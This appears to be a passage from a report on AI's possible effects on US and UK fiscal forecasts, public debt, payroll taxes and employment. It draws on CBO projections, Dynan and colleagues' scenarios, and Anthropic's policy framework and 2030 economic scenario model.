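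Each 0.1 points of annual productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, according to a summary of Luck's analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is little more than 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026). At that rate, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would reduce deficits by about $2 trillion, slightly more than the whole deficit for 2026. Luck worries that forecasts could instead be too optimistic. He attributes the recent rise in US productivity to firms shedding staff they had kept during the pandemic, and calculates that the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more if that effect runs out.

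Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts that show whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. The central forecast in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), which takes account of the October Budget, covers only the five years to 2031–32. The OBR also tests this forecast against an alternative economic scenario. Many of the growth paths economists have modelled diverge only in the 2030s or later, so a five-year forecast misses most of the disagreement about AI. For the longer run, the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) presents a baseline and several alternative scenarios, and separately discusses how AI could affect the labour share and tax receipts.

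In November 2025 the OBR projected that Britain's trend productivity growth would rise from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The OECD economists estimated that AI alone would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. If the OBR's projection included no gain from AI, adding the top of that range would more than double the projected growth rate.

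### What faster growth does to government debt

The interest rate, the growth rate and the primary deficit (non-interest spending minus revenue) determine how a government's debt changes relative to GDP.

debt next year = debt this year × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

Debt and the primary deficit are shares of GDP, and both rates include inflation. In this illustrative table, debt starts at 100 percent of GDP.

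| Growth | Interest rate | Debt after ten years, no primary deficit | Debt after ten years, primary deficit of 2% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 100% | 120% |
| 5% | 4% | 91% | 110% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% | 120% |

An extra percentage point of growth lowers debt by about 9 or 10 percent of GDP over the decade, but an equal rise in interest rates cancels the gain. In practice this would happen more slowly, because a government pays the new rate only on bonds it issues after the increase.

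Interest rates would probably rise, because firms with better investment opportunities want to borrow more and households that expect higher incomes save less. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note that CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. They add that foreign capital could hold rates down, while heavy spending on computers and power stations could push them up further.

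The United States has a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP. At an interest rate of 4.5 percent, the formula requires nominal growth of about 7.3 percent to keep debt at 100 percent of GDP. Swagel gave a similar answer when Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked him how much growth it would take. He estimated 7 to 8 percent nominal growth, or 5 to 6 percent after inflation, assuming interest rates of 4 to 5 percent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that 3 percent would be enough. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 3.5 to 4 percent a year for a decade. The formula overstates the growth needed because it holds the primary deficit fixed, while faster growth would normally shrink it. But with 3 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation, debt in the formula still rises by about 2 percent of GDP a year, so Bessent's figure depends on a large fall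 in the deficit.

Higher debt also raises interest rates. Swagel said that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP adds 0.015 percentage points to long-term rates. A rise in debt from 100 to 120 percent of GDP would therefore add 0.3 points, which would eventually cost the government about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. He called the effect modest, but warned that a sudden rise in rates would increase the deficit and then the debt, which would push rates up further.

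CBO has published a scenario with much faster productivity growth. In 2025, it projected that debt would reach 156 percent of GDP by 2055, or 113 percent if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Dynan and colleagues' updated calculation gives 175 and 136 percent for 2056.

Higher tax revenue contributes only 2 points of this 39-point improvement, and the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt contributes another 7. The remaining 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Under current law, a person's Social Security pension rises with prices after retirement, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. Dynan and colleagues also project that discretionary spending, the part Congress votes on each year, would fall from 6.1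 to 4.5 percent of GDP. They doubt that politicians would let all this happen, because discretionary spending has shown no trend relative to GDP in recent decades. A finance ministry that counts on the whole 39 points is therefore also assuming that voters will accept pensions and public services that are smaller relative to the economy.

### What a falling labour share does to payroll taxes

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that payroll taxes will raise $1,826 billion in 2026 and $2,666 billion in 2036, or 5.7 percent of GDP in both years. Receipts can keep pace with GDP only if taxable wages grow as fast as GDP.

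Suppose instead that AI makes the economy 10 percent larger by 2036 but the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. This is also an illustration, though the surveyed economists expected a fall of that size by 2050 after rapid AI progress. Total wages would be 8 percent lower than in CBO's projection (1.10 × 50/60 = 0.92). If the payroll tax took the same fraction of wages, its receipts would also be 8 percent lower, or about $220 billion a year. GDP would have to be 20 percent larger for receipts to match CBO's projection.

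Receipts can also fall short even if the labour share doesn't change. Social Security taxes apply only to earnings below a maximum, so a raise for someone already above it brings in no extra revenue.

Other taxes would bring in more money as profits grew, and total revenue might well rise. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security and part of Medicare, the health programme for older people. AEI reports that Social Security's retirement fund will exhaust its reserves in 2032. Before then, Congress has to decide whether to raise payroll taxes, reduce benefits or cover part of the cost from general revenue. If AI is about to shrink the labour share, a higher payroll tax would be a less reliable source of money than it appears in CBO's projection. Using general revenue would avoid that problem, but Dynan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on it would undermine the idea that workers have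 earned their benefits.

They calculate how debt would change in four scenarios that differ in who gains from AI, but don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. CBO projects that debt will be 175 percent of GDP in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
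| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | The top fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

Greater inequality improves the budget in this calculation because the top fifth of households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for the average household. In the last scenario the economy gains twice as much, yet debt is no lower, because the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15 percent of that income. They combine a rate of about 10 percent on ordinary new investments with 28 percent on existing assets and unusually high profits, then reduce the result to account for tax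 evasion. If highly paid workers shared in the gains and the government collected 25.9 percent of the extra income, debt would fall by 45 points, to about 81 percent of GDP. That difference depends on a rough estimate of a tax rate, which Congress could also change.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds similar limits. In its projections, an exceptional productivity boom cuts the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036, but more than half of that gain could be lost to higher interest rates, the shift from labour to capital, and effects that other studies leave out. For example, better medicine could mean that people draw pensions for longer, and an AI arms race could increase defence spending.

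The Budget Lab at Yale finds that debt would level off in its most optimistic scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). If AI replaces workers, the extra revenue from rapid growth could be only half as large by 2030 (Business Report, *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*). These studies give different amounts, but they all imply that a treasury needs to forecast labour's share of income as well as GDP.

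### Policies for different scenarios

Since nobody knows which scenario will occur, some economists and companies have drawn up separate policies for each. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States with three tiers, based mainly on the unemployment rate.

- **About 5 percent.** Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It would add wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse job after a layoff, along with training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles.
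- **About 10 percent.** The government would extend unemployment benefits and pay a monthly allowance to people who had used them up. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided that they apply to every firm.
- **Above historical peaks.** The government would replace lost income for years and look for new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic names several candidates, including higher capital gains taxes, a levy on AI use, universal basic income and a state investment fund, but is not ready to recommend any of them.

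Some policies that suit one tier do harm in another. Wage insurance pays people only after they find a new job, so it is a useful incentive when jobs exist but no help when there are none. Anthropic warns that measures designed for a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they tie income more closely to employment. It expects some of the earlier tools to be phased out if conditions approach the third tier.

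Dynan and colleagues, who work at Harvard and the Brookings Institution, match policies to their own scenarios and reach much the same list. If everyone gains, the main question is whether public spending should keep up with GDP. If inequality rises, Congress could expand benefits for poorer households or offer more services to everyone. Job losses would call for better unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. The victory of capital would call for public jobs, higher taxes on capital or public ownership of shares.

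The overlap offers some reassurance about Anthropic's proposals, because the company has a financial stake in which policies are chosen. A levy on AI use would raise its customers' costs, while employers or taxpayers in general would pay for longer unemployment benefits. Anthropic still includes the levy among its candidate policies and says it is willing to pay its fair share.

The evidence for individual policies varies. Studies of wage insurance have found good results in the United States and weaker ones in Canada and Germany. Training has a mixed record, although short programmes linked to specific employers have raised pay substantially. Universal basic income would be by far the most expensive policy. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

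### Triggers and the cost of being wrong

A trigger is a rule that starts a programme automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold. Before an emergency, legislators choose the indicator, the threshold, how long the indicator must stay past it and what ends the programme. The United States has had a trigger since 1970, when Congress created a scheme that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. The scheme often starts late and in some states but not others, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it. Anthropic suggests making the scheme automatic and uniform across states.

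Dynan and colleagues propose triggers for newer programmes. Help for displaced workers could start if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could start buying shares if capital's share of income rose above a set threshold. They argue that waiting for clear evidence can be harmful. When imports from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. If AI makes the owners of capital much richer, they may also gain enough political power to block a late response.

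The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger because it omits people who have stopped looking for work. In the last of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, all the gains go to capital and 4 percent of adults leave the labour force, yet unemployment is only 2 percentage points higher. Adding that to CBO's projected rate of 4.2 percent for 2032 gives about 6 percent, far below the threshold for Anthropic's second tier. The surveyed economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress show the same pattern. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but sets no thresholds for them.

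Policies triggered by high unemployment can also take effect when AI isn't the cause. Unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and nearly 15 percent in April 2020, both times for other reasons. This hardly matters for unemployment benefits, since people need the money however they lost their jobs. It would matter for a rule restricting how firms use AI, because in an ordinary recession such a rule might only delay the recovery. Its trigger would need a second condition, such as falling employment in the occupations where firms use AI most.

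Preparing for the wrong scenario can also do harm. If work becomes permanently scarce, the government might lower the retirement age to free up jobs, as Dynan and colleagues discuss. If work does not become scarce, the same policy would raise pension spending and shrink the workforce, and most governments would find it hard to raise the retirement age again. Tax credits for keeping staff can keep unproductive firms in business. A treasury that cuts taxes too early because it expects an AI boom risks adding to its debt. If it assumed an extra 0.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth and got CBO's figure of 0.1, the shortfall would be about $1.2 trillion over ten years, at the rate in Luck's analysis.

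Dynan and colleagues favour small programmes that would be useful in several scenarios and could be expanded later. They think unnecessary preparation might cost little, but they did not estimate the cost. Their argument is convincing for job-search help and modern benefit offices, which a country needs in any recession. It is less convincing for government purchases of shares, which expose taxpayers to losses if the government borrows the money.

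Triggers also do not suit policies that need a long head start, so a government has to rely on a forecast for these. In an investment account that earns 5 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $4,300 after thirty years but only $1,600 after ten, which is why Anthropic puts such accounts in its first tier.

### Whether developers' projections would help

AI companies know more than outsiders about several of the inputs to these forecasts. They test models for months before releasing them, but on 3 December 2025, when CBO completed the economic forecast for its February 2026 report, it could judge AI only by what was public. Official surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI, while developers can see which tasks customers give their models, how often, and whether they hand over the whole task or ask for help with part of it. Anthropic publishes some of this data in its Economic Index, which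 tracks how people in different occupations and industries use its model Claude.

Developers may have the greatest advantage in measuring research feedback. Published estimates of r, which determines whether that feedback speeds up or fades, vary widely, partly because research input is hard to measure. A company knows how many researchers it employs, how much computing power they use and how much of the work its models do. This information would probably narrow the range of estimates, though it would not settle every question about r.

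AI companies' investment plans matter more directly to a treasury. In 2026, long-term US interest rates reached their highest level in 24 years, and Ma lists borrowing by the companies that build AI data centres among the causes. Developers sign contracts for chips and electricity years ahead, so sharing their plans could help a finance ministry anticipate how much company borrowing will compete with its bonds for investors.

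However, much of the uncertainty is about things AI developers have no special knowledge of. Developers don't learn how quickly an accountant can become a nurse, how far the central bank will raise interest rates, or how easily diners will do without waiters by training models. In Dynan and colleagues' last scenario, the tax treatment of the extra income changes debt by 45 percent of GDP. AI companies can hire economists, as Anthropic has done, but those economists have to estimate these things from the same public evidence as everyone else.

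Developers also have conflicting interests in what their projections show. A company looking for investors benefits if people believe that AI will soon do much of the work that employers pay for. The same company may want voters and regulators to believe that few people will lose their jobs. It might also overstate job losses, to show that it takes the problem seriously or to encourage rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Because the direction of any bias is unclear, readers cannot easily adjust for it.

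Public data may be enough for many purposes. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, disagreement about AI progress explained little of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, so secret knowledge of the next model would have changed few of them. It would also do little to improve the projections in a ten-year budget, because the model will be on sale within months. Payroll records and tax returns show what happens to workers, which usage data cannot. A developer may see that an insurer now uses AI to write its claims letters, but not whether the clerks who used to write them have moved to other work.

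That argument is weaker for usage than for capabilities. Survey estimates of how many US firms use AI vary widely, and official statistics on jobs and productivity appear too late to give much warning. Usage data could help fill this gap, especially for governments that rely on triggers. The data would have to come from several developers, since each has different customers. Anthropic writes that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story", and calls for AI companies, including itself, to report on how customers use their systems and what happens to workforces.

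Governments therefore have more reason to obtain developers' data than to adopt their forecasts. A forecast still has some value as a record of what a company expects from its products, which outsiders can later compare with what happens and with what the company told investors. It is most useful when the company publishes each assumption separately. A budget office can then keep the developer's estimates of capability and usage, which the developer knows more about, and substitute its own assumptions about workers, interest rates and taxes.

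## Anthropic's 2026 scenarios for the US economy

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published a working paper with three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, along with a web page where anyone can replace its assumptions with their own. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, both known for earlier models of automation and growth, wrote the paper with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. They wanted economists who disagree about AI to be able to express their disagreement as different values for the same few inputs. Since 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted heavy losses of office jobs. Readers can use the model to check his warnings by seeing how fast AI would have to spread for unemployment to reach the levels he describes.

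### The five AI inputs

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy into tasks and each task into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance. They describe AI with five inputs: exposure (weighted by pay), diffusion (the share of instances in which somebody uses AI), the productivity gain in each of those instances, the automation share (the part of AI's work that is automation rather than augmentation), and the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

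For mid-2026, Anthropic's scenarios put exposure at 14 percent and diffusion at 10 percent, so AI handles about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The exposure figure comes from data on how people use Claude in different occupations. The diffusion figure is a judgement. In late 2025 the Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms used it for few of their tasks.

The gain per task starts between 35 and 57 percent, in line with field trials. An earlier Anthropic estimate from Claude conversations implied that AI makes people about five times as productive at the tasks they bring to it. The economists chose not to rely on that estimate, which would have made every scenario more dramatic.

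As in Acemoglu's estimate, multiplying the inputs by the labour share gives the approximate gain in TFP. For the middle scenario in 2030:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

In the formula, labour earns 60 percent of income, AI can help with 30 percent of tasks, people use it in 40 percent of instances of those tasks, and the logarithmic gain is 0.45. That gain is equivalent to work going 57 percent faster or costing 36 percent less. The automation share is not in the formula, but it affects who gets the gain.

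### Capital and job searches

GDP rises by 8.3 percent in the same scenario, much more than TFP, because firms add capital. When AI takes over a task completely, everything the employer used to spend on wages for that task goes to capital instead, even if the saving is small. Firms then want more computers and data centres, and the capital stock grows to 13.8 percent above its level without AI. The extra capital adds a little over 5 percentage points to GDP, TFP adds about 3, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

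Workers' share of the gain depends on how quickly firms can add that capital. The model uses an elasticity of capital supply of 3, so the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If capital were unlimited at its usual return, the average wage in the example would rise by about 5.5 percent. With an elasticity of 3, capital becomes scarcer and its return rises, so the wage rises by only about 2 percent.

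The scenarios divide workers into two groups and assume that AI affects the tasks of only the first. That group, cognitive occupations, includes management, professional, sales and office jobs and employs 62 percent of American workers. The second group includes everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer workers in the first group and more in the second, so some workers have to move from the first to the second.

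Workers take time to move between groups. In normal conditions, a job search outside a worker's own group is only 17 percent as effective as one inside it, which the economists calculated from records of how often people switch. They lower this figure to 8 percent in the middle scenario and 4 percent in the most extreme one, partly because managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office staff. When demand for cognitive workers falls, their wage also adjusts slowly, closing half the gap to its new market level each year, and employers lay off the people they no longer want at the current wage.

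### The three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same exposure and diffusion in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values themselves, using past studies to set a plausible range.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
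| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of needed extra jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The results are for the start of 2030. Except where the table gives another unit, they are percentages above or below the no-AI path.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
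|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP | 0 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +13.4 |
| Average wage | 0 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
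| Total capital income | 0 | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7 percent, about as much as Acemoglu projects, but in less than the ten years he expects it to take. The scenarios therefore leave out the lowest published estimates. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises at roughly the pace that Aghion and Bunel projected.

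The forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues give some idea of how likely these scenarios are. Growth between the start of 2025 and the start of 2030 averages about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.7 percent in the substantial one and 7.9 percent in the extreme one. The median economist expected 2.5 percent, or 3.3 percent if AI progress was rapid. Superforecasters and AI experts expected 3.7 percent in the rapid case. Growth in the substantial scenario is close to what all three groups expected if AI progress was rapid, and growth in the extreme scenario is more than double that.

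Even in the paper's extreme scenario, AI does a little under half of cognitive work, 90 percent of that without a worker. This is less automation than some reports suggest. Fortune (2026) described the scenario as a world where AI does almost all knowledge work autonomously, which is close to the wording on Anthropic's own web page. Users of the web page can choose higher values, and at the furthest settings unemployment is nearly 30 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*.

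The extreme scenario has also been the easiest to turn into a headline. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* reported that an internal model projected US output approaching $44 trillion, which is the GDP figure for the extreme scenario. GDP is $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $34.1 trillion in the modest one.

### Why workers' total income hardly changes

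In the extreme scenario, the fall in the labour share cancels out the growth in income (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase.

Within that unchanged total, the combined pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, because there are fewer jobs and they pay less. The combined pay of other occupations rises by about half. In the model, workers such as builders and nurses' aides earn more without becoming more productive, because the economy needs more of their work as it grows and few displaced office workers manage to join them.

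The winners could afford to compensate the losers. Without AI, cognitive workers would earn 37 percent of GDP (62 percent of labour's 60 percent). Losing 31 percent of that income would cost them 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP, or about 9 percent of the larger GDP with AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of this size would make up the loss, and compare it to Social Security and Medicare combined. They add that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

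Anthropic's scenarios also put the economy's gain at almost three times the cognitive workers' loss, but that gain is measured in GDP, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The model's capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP and loses 5 percent of its value a year. When the stock is 56 percent larger, replacing what wears out takes roughly another 10 percent of no-AI GDP. That leaves a gain of about 22 percent, which is still nearly twice the loss. The difference would be smaller if much of the new capital were AI hardware, which wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30 percent a year in Epoch AI's GATE model.

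### How much the results depend on capital and wages

Workers' total income is unchanged largely because of the value assumed for one uncertain number, the elasticity of capital supply. Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with other values. The last column is the product of their figures for GDP and the labour share.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | GDP, extreme | Labour share, extreme | Total labour income, extreme |
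|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scarce capital) | −1.6% | −9.2% | +21.3% | 41.2% | about −17% |
| 3 (main case) | +2.1% | +9.7% | +32.4% | 45.2% | about 0 |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | +37.2% | 46.9% | about +7% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | +43.3% | 49.1% | about +17% |

With scarce capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below the no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above it. The economists acknowledge that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that companies can finance computing capacity from anywhere in the world and build it in a year or two. That is plausible for data centres but less so for the power stations and grid connections they need, so the scarce-capital row deserves as much attention as the main case.

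The worst combination of assumptions for workers does not require very powerful AI, and a government that watches only for very high growth could miss it. In a footnote, the economists keep the capability, use and gain from the substantial scenario, but assume scarce capital, 90 percent automation, no new tasks and very slow job searches. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

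Even if everything the extreme scenario assumes about AI is correct, its unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is uncertain, because it depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts and economists have no agreed estimate of that speed. If cognitive wages fell immediately to their market level, they would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, and overall unemployment would be 3.1 percent. If wages closed just a tenth of the gap to that level each year, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI, and unemployment would reach 15.2 percent.

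The number of new tasks has a similarly large effect. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new cognitive tasks. According to research that the paper cites, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks over the next thirty years. If the extreme scenario used that later ratio of 0.5 and kept its other inputs, the paper's equations would put the eventual loss of cognitive jobs implied by AI use in 2030 at about 10 percent instead of about 23 percent.

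### What the public expects

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

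Opinions differed widely. About a quarter of adults thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52 percent expected that by 2030 it could run a small online business with no employees. While 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time, even on a task that suits it.

The economists converted each person's answers into model inputs and ran the model on them. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment was 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, gives these figures as 10 percent and around 5 percent.

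Only 3,259 people answered all five items this calculation needs, partly because the survey randomly asked people about either 2027 or 2030, and the model uses only the 2030 answers. If the split was roughly even, about six in ten of those asked about 2030 answered all five. Most of the rest were presumably unsure about at least one, so the result describes people with an opinion on every item.

NPR's *A new Anthropic model* reported that the average survey respondent projects a significant boost to growth, but respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment. The growth figure comes from the model, and it also reflects the choice of tasks in the survey. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks, which the economists translate into 71 percent of knowledge work. Cognitive workers gave a median answer of 27 percent when asked what share of their own working hours AI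 could handle by 2030. That would put exposure at about 17 percent of the whole economy, below even the modest scenario.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek had acknowledged the difficulty in July, telling Lichtenberg (2026), "We are driving in the fog". A treasury that wants an expected value for GDP in 2030 has to supply its own weights and consider combinations of exposure and diffusion that the paper doesn't present. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that he expects AI to improve very fast but spread slowly. If exposure were 50 percent and diffusion 20 percent, for example, people would use AI for 10 percent of the economy's work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario.

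The scenarios also leave out robots, which makes the outlook for people outside cognitive occupations look better than it otherwise would. Their large raises in the extreme scenario depend on machines being unable to do their work. If robots became capable and cheap, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and electricians might face the same pressure on pay as accountants.

The model also cannot produce a recession. When one worker in eight is unemployed, households cut their spending and other firms lay people off. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, lists this among the model's omissions, along with financial turmoil and political opposition to data centres. Adding weak demand would probably raise unemployment in the extreme scenario. Policy responses, which the model also omits, could lower it, since a central bank would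 cut interest rates and Congress would probably extend benefits.

Research feedback has almost no effect on the model's results. Research spending is a share of GDP, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger, and new ideas make people more productive without improving AI. By 2030, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Anthropic writes on its web page that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The economists included the results of that self-improvement in their assumptions about how capable AI will be in 2030, so the model can't be used to judge whether it will happen.

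The model also excludes catastrophic risks. The evening before publication, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Gizmodo mocked the economists for omitting that outcome. An economic model can reveal little about it, but the omission matters to anyone using the scenarios to decide whether faster AI progress is desirable, because the fastest scenario looks the richest.

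The paper's projections end in 2030, three and a half years after its starting data, so they aren't a long-run forecast in the usual sense. CBO, by comparison, projects the budget over ten and thirty years. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they expect robots to matter later. Their results describe an economy in the middle of a transition, with too little capital and many people between jobs. In the model's long run, both groups of workers earn the same wage, which is usually higher than it would be without AI.

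The model gives no reason to expect growth of 15 percent to last beyond 2030. In the model, AI can affect at most 62 percent of tasks, and in the extreme scenario it does 30 percent of all work by 2030. Once people use it for most of the other tasks it can affect, that source of growth runs out. For long-run planning, the model is more useful as a guide to what to measure in the next few years, because exposure, diffusion and re-employment times will show which path the economy is on before GDP does.

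### Criticism from other economists

Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, according to Anthropic's web page. They include Acemoglu, his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo, David Autor of MIT and Christopher Tonetti, who built the model of weak links with Jones. Anthropic credits them with two improvements to its scenarios: capital now earns a higher return as AI spreads, and pay in the two groups of occupations can diverge. Anthropic did not ask the economists to endorse the conclusions.

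The page also lists unattributed criticisms that the model does not yet address. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, but in the model they must, because the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Making a task cheaper therefore increases demand for it by only half as much as the labour it saves, so employers always need fewer people for the same group of tasks. Radiology, where employment has grown since 2016, is a counterexample. An elasticity above one would allow AI-assisted occupations to grow, and the paper acknowledges that some published estimates are that high.

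Another complaint is that the model cannot follow individuals. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, and an accountant who becomes a builder immediately earns what other builders earn. Studies of real layoffs find that people who change occupation often take substantial pay cuts, so the model understates what displacement costs them. It also cannot show whether the losses fall on people near retirement or on recent graduates.

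Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one reviewer argued that AI could accelerate technological progress much more than the model allows. Jason Furman, who was chief economist in the Obama administration, raised the opposite concern in a discussion with McCrory at Harvard on 24 September. He said that parts of the economy that AI cannot automate may limit the overall gain, according to 赵's Chinese report of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*.

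All these objections except Furman's come from Anthropic's own summary. By publishing it, Anthropic was more open about unfinished research than companies usually are, but readers cannot tell how strongly any reviewer felt or whether the summary softened their views.

### Amodei's warnings and McCrory's reading of the data

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. In a Fortune article comparing Amodei with McCrory, Lichtenberg (2026) traces how his warnings have changed since. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. By May he sounded more hopeful, saying people could get ten times as much done if AI did 90 percent of a job and they spent all their time on the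 other 10 percent. But in June he suggested that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

McCrory has been much calmer. In a July 2026 essay drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's research, he found no material rise in US unemployment because of AI. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He noted that no occupation in the government's catalogue has all its tasks done by Claude, and that experts get better results from it than novices do. But he also found that hiring of young workers had softened in the most exposed jobs.

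The company's usage data had already been somewhat at odds with Amodei's warnings. In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs in a sample of 2 million Claude conversations.

McCrory and Amodei contradict each other less than it seems. McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. That would hold in all three of the model's scenarios, because they hardly diverge before 2028. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, and the earliest part of that period has already passed without the predicted rise. For unemployment to reach even the lower half of his range by May 2030, the economy would have to follow something like the extreme scenario, in which AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years and people get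 no new cognitive tasks.

McCrory is cautious about jobs but not about growth. At Harvard he estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. That is more than the roughly 1.5 points the paper associates with the substantial scenario. Firms would first have to reorganise their data and procedures, and he thinks this is why the gains have not yet appeared in national statistics.

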